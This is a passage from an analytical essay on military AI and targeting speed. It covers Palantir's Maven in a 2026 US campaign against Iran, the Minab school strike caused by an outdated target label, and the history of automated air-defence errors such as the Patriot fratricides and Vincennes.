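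Maven then pairs the target with a weapon. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike and suggests a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. A commander selects the option on a screen. Klare writes that human officers "supposedly" review every target before anyone orders a strike. Aircraft or missiles then have to reach the radar. After the strike, the system can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

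Some of the time saved has little to do with AI. According to Stanley, commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems and now need only one. Staff who no longer have to copy coordinates between screens will work faster even if every decision takes as long as before. Better databases could have saved some of that time without AI. Developers are still trying to speed up the other steps. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, June 2026) describes one such project.

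### Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days

The United States reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. By the White House's count, it struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That total included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. The White House claimed that all the targets were legitimate, but news organisations documented the destruction of civilian facilities.

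Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, confirmed that his forces used AI to sift data. He said it could cut processes from hours or even days to seconds, according to CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* (a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). His statement is good evidence that AI shortened some steps, but it doesn't show how many of the 13,000 strikes would have happened without it.

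The first day's count is especially weak evidence, because planners can prepare the opening strikes of a war for weeks or months. Software that selects targets quickly should matter more on later days, when staff have to assess damage and find new targets, but the average then fell to roughly a third of the first day's count. Crews also tire, munitions run down and the easiest targets go first, so the drop doesn't show that Maven failed, only that target selection was one of several limits on the tempo. Air forces could also fight at a high tempo before machine learning. In 1991, the coalition fighting Iraq flew more than 100,000 sorties in about six weeks.

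To estimate AI's contribution, a researcher would need to know how many targets the software nominated, how many nominations officers rejected, and how long similar strikes took without the software. The US military has not published these figures for Iran, and may not have them. According to CNA, officials acknowledged using AI targeting in a 2024 airstrike that killed a student, but the military later said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had contributed to particular strikes.

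Another popular figure predates the war. CNA's commentary repeats a 2024 Georgetown University finding that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had used AI to cut a team of 2,000 to 20. The original comparison was looser, between about 20 people using Maven in exercises and a targeting cell of about 2,000 two decades earlier, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the corps's soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. Both sets of figures are for software from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how productive or accurate the system was in 2026.

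A smaller staff leaves less time for each target. If 20 people worked eight hours each on 340 targets, they would have about 28 minutes of staff time per target, including review. With 1,000 targets, they would have less than ten. But a high tempo doesn't by itself rule out careful review. A commander who wanted an officer to spend an hour checking each of the 340 targets would need only about 43 officers on eight-hour shifts. Each target would wait an hour longer, but the number struck per day need not fall, because the officers could work in parallel. An army that uses the time it saves to cut staff rather than to check targets has chosen to do so, and that choice is harder to defend after the strike on a school in Minab, which the next section examines.

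### Whether the faster side wins

The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy, as CNA quotes it, calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned systems. Speed here could mean adopting AI quickly or making battlefield decisions quickly, but the warning about moving too slowly seems to be about adoption. An army could adopt AI faster than its rivals and still use it to make slower, better decisions.

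Chinese military writers have made a similar case about decisions. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) collected forecasts by Chinese military thinkers, some of whom expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. But Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found defence experts worried that technical problems would keep their country from benefiting from military AI. Each side can cite the other's writing as a reason to hurry, but such writing isn't evidence that the faster side would win.

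Speed clearly matters in some battles. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away. By the time American forces had worked out where a launcher had fired from, it could be miles away. Armed drones later shortened the delay between finding a target and firing at it, because the same aircraft could do both. Software that identifies a launcher ten minutes sooner may allow forces to hit it before it moves.

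Because factories don't move, spending an extra hour checking most of the 1,450 industrial targets in Iran would probably have had little downside. A mistake about what was inside could have killed many people. Using one fast procedure for every kind of target sacrifices accuracy even when there is time for more checks.

Supporters of speed often appeal to John Boyd's OODA loop, and his early work partly supports them. As a fighter pilot in Korea, he observed that pilots who went through the loop faster than their opponents gained a decisive edge. But Boyd revised the idea for two decades, and Raska (2025) argues in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that orientation became the centre of his theory. Culture, experience and analysis feed into orientation, which shapes what people notice as well as what they decide. In this reading, an army gains more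 by confusing the enemy than by acting quickly.

If a headquarters mistakes inflatable decoys for missile launchers, doubling its speed makes it waste missiles twice as fast. It may also learn of the error sooner, if its damage reports are accurate and someone is willing to believe them. The best argument for speed is that a faster decision loop allows more corrections. But making those corrections requires the ability to reinterpret events. Raska wants to protect that ability and fears that opaque software trained on old data will weaken it.

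In *Untying the OODA Loop*, Sam White (2026) of the US Army War College argues that automation is turning the loop into a straight line from prediction to action. Software merges observing and orienting into a ready-made picture, forecasts what the enemy will do, and then acts by itself once its confidence passes a threshold that a commander set earlier. The system tries to act before the enemy does, rather than react sooner as Boyd's pilot did, and it doesn't necessarily understand why the enemy would act. An opponent who knows how the software predicts could feed it false signals to provoke a useful response. White wants commanders to demand near-certainty in an ambiguous crisis and accept lower confidence in fast defensive fighting, and to have staff regularly reconstruct the reasoning behind machine plans by hand.

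A reader who commented on White's article argued that he had conceded too much, because a tailored picture of the battlefield only improves observation, and software that supplies it may bypass orientation instead of speeding it up. White had compared such software to the way experienced commanders recognise a familiar pattern and respond at once, which the psychologist Gary Klein studied. But Klein's experts also notice what is missing, imagine how a plan might fail and work out a story that explains the facts. The DASH results are consistent with the reader's objection, since the tests measured how quickly tools produced plans and whether judges thought the plans would work, but not whether anyone would notice that the scenario itself was a deception.

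*Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues for a middle position, in which commanders match their decisions to the pace of events. The essay is about contests over what people believe, where the situation keeps changing while a staff is deciding. A quick decision based on one snapshot may be out of date by the time anyone carries it out, but a staff that waits for a better picture may miss its chance. The advice is sensible, but the essay offers no way to measure the match, so a commander cannot use it to choose between acting now and waiting ten minutes.

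The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay give a different reason to doubt that machines will be decisive. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, so people use more of it, and that this makes good data and judgment more valuable. Judgment here means deciding what matters and how much. A model may estimate that a strike has an 80% chance of destroying a bridge, but someone still has to decide whether destroying it is worth the risk to the people crossing it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in much of logistics, and to struggle where an enemy corrupts the data or the goals are in dispute.

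DASH-2 gives their argument some support. When software offers 300 solutions to one problem, producing another takes almost no effort, and the hard part is choosing among them. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the experiments, told SIGNAL Media that a person would always make the final decision, but that the number of available decisions was growing faster and faster. If officers have no more time or training for judgment than before, they will give each decision less thought.

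However, commanders can make some judgments in advance. The DASH-2 tools ranked their options by the commander's intent, and White's thresholds would let a commander decide beforehand how much certainty an attack requires. Instructions that take an hour to write carefully could then guide thousands of quick decisions. This works as long as the fight resembles the one the commander imagined. If the enemy moves a headquarters into a hospital overnight and the instructions mention only headquarters, the software may rank the hospital highly as a target, and someone has to notice the change before the strike.

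## What machines remember, and the Minab school strike

The operators in DASH-3 who forgot what their documents said were limited by both working memory and long-term memory. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about, such as a grid reference between reading it and typing it, while long-term memory holds what the person learned an hour or a decade ago.

The psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed decades of experiments in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) and concluded that adults can hold about four chunks in working memory at once. A chunk is anything a person already knows as a unit, so the letters F, B and I are one chunk for most Americans but three for someone who has never heard of the agency. George Miller's older estimate of about seven came partly from tests in which people could silently rehearse or group the items. Experienced operators can follow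 more than four readings partly because they group them into chunks. For example, an operator who recognises six readings as the sign of a blocked filter has to remember only one thing.

In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later measured how much less time he needed to learn them again. He saved 58% of the time after 20 minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. Murre and Dros found a similar pattern when they repeated the experiment with a single subject in 2015. People remember meaningful material for longer than syllables, but they still tend to forget it fastest soon after learning it.

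Forgetting can be useful because people tend to lose facts they no longer need, many of which are out of date. This is one reason few people give an old address by mistake. A computer keeps a twenty-year-old record as readily available as yesterday's, unless someone has set a rule about the age of records.

### Four machine stores

Developers put information into a language model's weights, or parameters, by training it on text. Each passage slightly changes many weights, so a fact has no single location that anyone could look up. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) estimates that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for models much larger than those tested, a model with 100 billion weights could hold about 45 gigabytes, or 360 times the billion bits that Bostrom cites for an adult's long-term memory.

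A model retrieves facts from its weights less reliably than it stores them. It reconstructs a fact as it generates text, and whether it succeeds can depend on how the question is worded. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could usually name Tom Cruise's mother but usually failed to name her son when given her name. The weights also stop changing when training ends, so the knowledge stored in them has a cut-off date. Developers can train the model further, but new training may damage old knowledge, and it is still difficult to correct one fact reliably without disturbing others.

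The context window is closer to working memory. Users or programs put text into it, and the model weighs the parts of that text against each other as it produces each piece of its answer, a process called attention. A window of a million tokens holds about 1,500 pages. The contents disappear when the session ends unless other software saves them. In a long session the window can fill up, and many products then replace the oldest material with a summary. The summary may record that two pumps are out of service but leave out which two.

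Databases are separate from the model, and people or programs enter the records. An exact query returns every record with a given value, such as all sites labelled as naval facilities. A semantic search converts the query and each document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose lists are most similar to the query's. This helps when the wording differs, but it can miss the one document that matters. A well-kept database rarely loses records, but they become wrong when the world changes and nobody updates them. A query returns these outdated records as quickly as correct ones.

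Industrial plants also log their measurements, using software called a historian. Ten thousand sensors, read automatically once a second, produce 864 million readings a day. To save space, historians commonly discard readings that differ little from their neighbours. When an engineer looks up a sensor by name and time, the software fills the gaps with estimates, so a graph may look complete even if it is missing a pressure spike that lasted half a second. A logged reading doesn't go out of date as a label does, because it belongs to a particular moment. It can still mislead if the sensor's calibration had drifted, or if a technician later moved the sensor to another pipe without renaming it.

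### How well models find what they hold

In the simplest test of a context window, a model has to find one odd sentence hidden in a long text. Recent models usually pass, partly because the question and the hidden sentence share words. Modarressi and colleagues removed this overlap in *NoLiMa* (2025). The text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with the city. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, only a quarter of its context window. Most of the other models fell to less than half of their short-text scores.

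Newer models do much better on some tasks of this kind. In the MRCR test, which OpenAI published in 2025, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem about tapirs, and the model must reproduce, say, the third poem. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on the version with eight matching requests and a million tokens, against 18.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that found all eight poems and picked one at random would be right 12.5% of the time, so the older model did little better than guessing. An operator using the newer model to retrieve the third of eight similar maintenance reports would still get the wrong text uncomfortably often.

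Choosing what goes into the window still matters when the window is larger. Hong, Troynikov and Huber, of the database company Chroma, tested 18 models in *Context Rot* (2025). The models answered one set of questions better when given only the relevant parts of a chat history, about 300 tokens, than when given the full history of about 113,000 tokens. Chroma sells software for finding relevant passages, so it has an interest in this result, but *NoLiMa* supports the same conclusion.

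Memory across sessions is harder because the facts change between sessions. *LongMemEval* (Wu et al., 2025) has 500 questions about long chat histories between a user and an assistant. Some need facts from several sessions or the order of events, some have no answer in the history, and some concern facts that the user later changed. For example, a user might mention living in Leeds and, three months later, a move to York. Commercial assistants and models with long context windows lost about 30% of their accuracy when they had to remember information across sessions.

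Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025) tested how systems handle outdated facts more directly in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*. They gave systems a long list of facts in which later entries contradicted earlier ones, and told them to trust the later ones. When an answer required combining two or more facts, the main systems compared got less than 10% right. These were mostly models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably do better. The task was easier than real record-keeping in one respect, because the newer fact was always in the same list as the older one.

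### Copies, shift changes and rare faults

A trained model is a file, so it takes minutes to copy exactly, whereas a new officer needs years of training and still won't know everything the old one did. If an AI controller at one waterworks learns to recognise a failing pump, the company can install the same weights at fifty others that afternoon, though how well they work will depend on how similar the pumps are. The copies also share every mistake, so if one misreads an unfamiliar signal, they all will. Fifty human operators would probably read it in several different ways, and some would get it right.

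Machine records can also pass information from one shift to the next. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea in July 1988, the day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump's pipework for maintenance. The night shift started the pump, apparently without knowing this. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The valve work and the pump had separate permits, and neither referred to the other. An electronic record that displayed the missing valve beside the pump's start button might have prevented the disaster. Storing the permits on a computer without linking them would have been no better than keeping them on paper.

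Large databases have the clearest advantage over a person's experience when faults are rare. Suppose one kind of bearing failure occurs once every hundred turbine-years. A technician who looks after five turbines will see it about once in 20 years, and may retire before seeing it again. A shared database covering 200 turbines gains about two cases a year. When vibration readings start to resemble an earlier case, software can retrieve the record of that case, including what the crew did, within seconds. This helps only if the crew recorded the cause correctly. If they wrongly blamed a loose bolt, every site that consults the database will get the same wrong diagnosis.

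### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the US campaign against Iran, a strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. US records still listed the building as a military facility.

Satellite images examined in Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) show the school building inside a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps in 2013, and later behind its own walls with separate public entrances. Human Rights Watch (2026) also found a separate entrance from the street. The New York Times (2026) dates the fencing to between 2013 and 2016, and describes a sports field painted on the asphalt and walls painted blue and pink. Bloomberg's investigation, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026),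 reports that the walls were finished by 2017 and describes play markings in a 2018 image. All these dates are at least eight years before the strike.

The base next to the school was still there. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base", according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026). Even so, an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that each target is military, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains, and a school doesn't become a lawful target because it is near one.

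The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump has suggested that Iran was to blame, but the evidence against that is strong. According to The New York Times, a preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, no other country in the conflict uses Tomahawk missiles, and a verified video shows a Tomahawk hitting the adjacent base that day. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks hit the school and its grounds, but the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* could not verify the number.

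The best public count of the dead comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts. According to the Associated Press, it identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. A United Nations mission also gave 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Minab's prosecutor announced 156 in April, including 120 pupils and an unborn child, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Iranian officials had earlier reported at least 175 deaths. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, whereas the Associated Press says state media gave 168 as the total. One of the two outlets may have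 confused the number of children with the total.

### How the old label survived

Nearly everything known about what happened inside the US military comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Several of their claims are consistent across news organisations, but readers can't check them against documents.

In March, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given Central Command data on the building that included a code marking it as a military target. Officers there then used that data to create the strike coordinates. The agency's main target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

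One of the unconnected systems reportedly held a correction. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said an analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 and logged remarks about them in that system. The Associated Press's official said an analyst had identified the building as a school, which would give a later reader much more reason to stop a strike than a remark about new walls. In both accounts, the information never reached the people developing targets.

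Others looked at the site after 2019 and did not change its label. A letter to the Defense Secretary on the website of the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) complains that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". An incorrect entry can look better supported after several people have approved it. But if each reviewer starts from the previous reviewer's conclusion, the later approvals may add no evidence.

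Three sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Common Dreams repeated CNN's claim, so they don't confirm it independently. If the sources are right, the databases marked old information as old, which is part of what a good data store should do. The published accounts describe warnings about the Iranian target records in general, and it is unclear whether any warning was specific to the Minab site.

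### What a few days left out

Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first attack compressed the time for finalising targets. The New Indian Express, drawing on the same investigation, reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in past conflicts, but the officials said much of that work took several minutes with Palantir's Maven software.

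Even so, analysts could probably have rechecked every target once in a few days. If comparing a current satellite image with the target file took 15 minutes, about 31 analysts could check 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift, though difficult sites would take longer. The intelligence agencies keep dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the regional commands, according to The New York Times.

US doctrine includes such a check, an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts examine the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but nobody has said publicly whether analysts vetted the Minab target.

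Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one after cuts by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Officials told Bloomberg that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the site, but they could not say whether a review would have exposed the error. The military also keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals, but it was outdated, like the target database. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date while he worked there, and that the cuts stopped his office's work on updating it.

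### People or AI

Early reports mostly did not blame the software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who agree, and argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. An internet search would have found the school, and even Iranian business listings included it.

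History supports this view, because it shows that a military can bomb the wrong building from an outdated record without using machine learning. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA relied on old maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had checked the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was spread thin.

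The label at Minab was also wrong before Maven could have affected it, because the school had its own walls by about 2017, when Project Maven began. Nothing published suggests that software produced the classification or decided by itself to attack.

Later reporting describes a different role for the software. According to officials cited by Bloomberg, staff fed the site into Maven with its old classification, and the site emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Some Central Command personnel relied too much on the system's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain where that expectation came from. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

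Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true. A program may work as its contract requires while its users believe it does more, and people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that such misunderstandings are not uncommon. Analysts who believe the software checks the age of records have less reason to check it themselves, so the check can stop without anyone having decided to drop it.

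Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the error depends on which AI and which data. A model that compared new satellite images with old ones might well have caught the change, but one that read only the target database would have repeated the military label, however quickly it worked. The military already had computer vision that could compare the images, but by Albergotti's account reviewers normally sent a site for that analysis after noticing an anomaly themselves. Reviewers with outdated information most needed the comparison but had little reason to ask for it.

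Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, held commanders responsible. He told the reporters that there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. But he also described targeting as a neglected career and said that as early as 2017 he could barely fill posts in it. He seems right about responsibility, because commanders chose the timetable and could have delayed strikes on fixed sites such as this one.

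### After the strike

The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The inquiry began in March under an officer from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April, but Central Command then held on to them. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Bloomberg's sources said that advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. EconoTimes reported that it was still unpublished on 23 October. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress contain provisions to force its release. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

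The delay may also have kept the lessons from people who needed them. Cohen's sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from interviews, so that only a handful of officers could see it while other commanders were still ordering strikes on Iran. As of early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official disputed that this was a lapse and said the independent inquiry was meant to replace that stage.

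Central Command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The command also added more public information to its targeting process and strengthened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but outsiders can't tell how well the checks work without knowing how many errors they missed and how many false alarms they raised.

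These changes use the speed of software to look for reasons against a strike, probably its best use in a case like this. A program could compare 1,000 target files with maps, business listings and recent images overnight, then flag the fifty that looked odd for officers to check. Someone would still have to act on the warnings, and commanders reportedly set earlier ones aside.

Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. For about seven years, one government computer had reportedly held the information that might have saved the children in Minab, but another gave the attack's planners the wrong label. If Maven flags a school today, a person still has to enter the correction in the main database, or the next planner who opens the file will still see it labeled a naval facility.

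## Weapons that must fire within seconds

The planners of the Minab strike had days to check a building that could not move. A warship's crew may have half a minute to stop a missile flying a few metres above the sea, because the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. A radar can first detect such a missile at a distance of roughly

*d* ≈ 4.12 (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

where *d* is in kilometres, and *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the way air bends radar waves slightly downwards, which carries them a little beyond the visible horizon. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, the distance is about 28 kilometres. A supersonic missile at 850 metres a second covers that in about 33 seconds, and a subsonic one at 300 metres a second takes about 92.

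### Where the seconds go

The crew can't spend all of this time deciding. If the radar turns once every 4 seconds and needs three sightings to confirm a real object, confirmation takes up to 12 seconds. If the ship's interceptor missile averages 700 metres a second and has to hit the attacker at least 5 kilometres away, it needs about 7 seconds of flight.

| Seconds after the missile crosses the horizon | Missile at 850 m/s | Missile at 300 m/s |
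|---|---|---|
| Radar confirms the track | 12 | 12 |
| Last chance to launch | 19.5 | 68 |
| Interception at 5 km | 27 | 75 |
| Impact, if nothing stops the missile | 33 | 92 |
| **Time left for identification and decision** | **7.5** | **56** |

A trained operator can press a button well within 7.5 seconds, but has little chance to question the label on the screen. The crew has nearly a minute against the slower missile, which is enough time to try a radio call or ask another ship what it has detected.

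Against the slower missile, the crew also has time for a second try. If the crew needs 2 seconds to see that an interceptor has missed, it can launch the first one as late as 55 seconds after detection and still have time for another. Against the faster missile, it would have to launch the first interceptor slightly before the missile came over the horizon to have time for a second, so the crew's best option is to fire two at once.

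Software that identified the fast missile and decided instantly would save at most those 7.5 seconds. A radar aircraft at 3,000 metres would detect the same missile from about 235 kilometres, over four and a half minutes before impact. A navy that can afford to keep such an aircraft in the air gains far more time from it than from faster software.

### How machines and crews divide the work

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy began fitting to its ships in 1980, is a ship's last defence. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, it searches for approaching objects by radar, compares their speed and course with set limits, and opens fire without anyone's approval. It then tracks both the target and the outgoing shells and corrects its aim to bring them together, also without human input. Its range is only about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile travelling at 850 metres a second crosses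 in less than two seconds. US officials told CNN that in January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a missile from Yemen that had come within about a mile of the ship.

Aegis, in service since 1983, connects a ship's main radar to its computers and longer-range missiles. The crew writes rules in advance that define threats by their speed, height, course and identification signals. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes several modes of Aegis in his book *Army of None* (2018). In most of them, a person has to act before Aegis fires a missile. In the most automatic mode, Aegis fires at whatever fits the rules unless someone stops it.

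The US Army has used the ground-based Patriot system against aircraft and missiles since the 1980s. Its computer sorts radar tracks into types, such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and missiles that home in on radars, and ranks them by danger. In semi-automatic mode, an operator approves each launch. In automatic mode, Patriot launches unless the operator intervenes.

Engineers wrote the rules for all three systems, which entered service long before modern machine learning. Armed forces thus accepted machine-speed firing decades ago for the narrow job of shooting at fast objects coming towards the defender. Not using such a system can also be dangerous. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, but it was on standby and never fired.

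### A fighter-bomber and an airliner

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. According to the British inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, using criteria that were too broad. The aircraft didn't answer the automatic signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the sky.

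The crew had about a minute and trusted the symbol on the screen. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. The time pressure therefore came partly from the wrong label, since only a real missile would have required a quick shot.

Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the software misidentified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Scharre writes that officers had ordered the launchers to be made ready, not fired. But the system was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired once they were ready.

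The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005. Patriot had done well against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged, but coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties through the same airspace. If the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be for friendly aircraft. The Board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

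The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake on 3 July 1988, when they misread their Aegis system's correct data on an approaching aircraft. While the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military jets, and flew towards the ship. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. The tapes showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them and transmitting a military code. The captain fired two missiles, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

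The captain decided to fire about 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat. In his report, Fogarty blamed stress and said the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. The attack on the Stark a year earlier had given them a reason to expect an attack. But the captain of the frigate USS Sides, which was tracking the same aircraft, judged that it was not a threat, so the shortage of time made a mistake more likely but not inevitable.

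The equipment was partly to blame. The large screens didn't show the aircraft's altitude, so an operator had to compare successive readings on a small display to tell whether it was climbing. An operator had also probably left the identification equipment pointed at the airport, where it picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. The system had also reassigned the airliner's first track number to a distant US aircraft that was descending, and some later analysts suspect this caused further confusion.

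People chose to fire on both the Tornado and the airliner, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved either. The Patriot crew needed a reason to doubt the computer's label, and the Vincennes crew needed to see the computer's record in a form they couldn't misread. Giving the computer more authority would not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had mislabeled it. It might have saved the airliner, because a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would probably not have matched sensible firing rules.

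### Drones that lose their pilots

Machine learning is most useful when engineers cannot specify in advance what a target looks like, as with a truck parked under trees. It is less useful for detecting a missile approaching a ship at 850 metres a second, which stands out by its speed alone.

Most attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link to a pilot, and the link often fails in the last few hundred metres because the enemy jams it or the drone drops behind trees or a hill. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video while the link still works. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The software reacts faster than the pilot would, but its main advantage is that it does not need the link.

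In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar reported that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to fewer than one and a half. However, the figures come from a wartime industry and its customers, and no independent test has shown how well the guidance works in fog, against camouflage, or when two similar vehicles cross in front of the camera.

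Evidence of fuller autonomy is weaker still. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Matt Mande, states that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything from planning its route to choosing its target, though Russia's V2U comes closest. Later it states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The two passages may use different definitions, but the paper doesn't settle the question. A V2U wreck shows which chips and cameras the drone carried, but it's much harder to tell from the wreck whether a person had approved the last target.

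Figures for drone warfare as a whole don't help much here, because most of the drones still have human pilots. Bondar and Mande attribute about 80% of strike missions on both sides to drones, and *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties. Bondar and Mande also count three to six people behind each strike by a small drone, including a pilot, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander to approve the attack. An army short of soldiers has a reason to automate some of this work even if doing so saves no time.

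### Many attackers at once

Drones arriving in large numbers can overwhelm a defence even though each is far slower than an anti-ship missile. Russia launched about 5,300 long-range drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, according to CSIS, or about 170 a day, compared with 222 missiles in the whole month. A typical drone of this kind flies at about 50 metres a second and takes about 200 seconds to cover 10 kilometres. A crew that spends 20 seconds on each drone can deal with ten in that time, so if twenty arrive together, ten get through.

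Software can divide the targets among the guns. With 20 drones and six guns, there are 6<sup>20</sup> ways to assign a gun to each drone, or about 3.7 quadrillion. No crew could compare them all, but an optimiser can quickly find a good assignment without trying every one. Learned models can also help to tell drones from birds or pick out the sound of an engine. However, six guns can still fire at only six targets at a time, and their ammunition is still limited.

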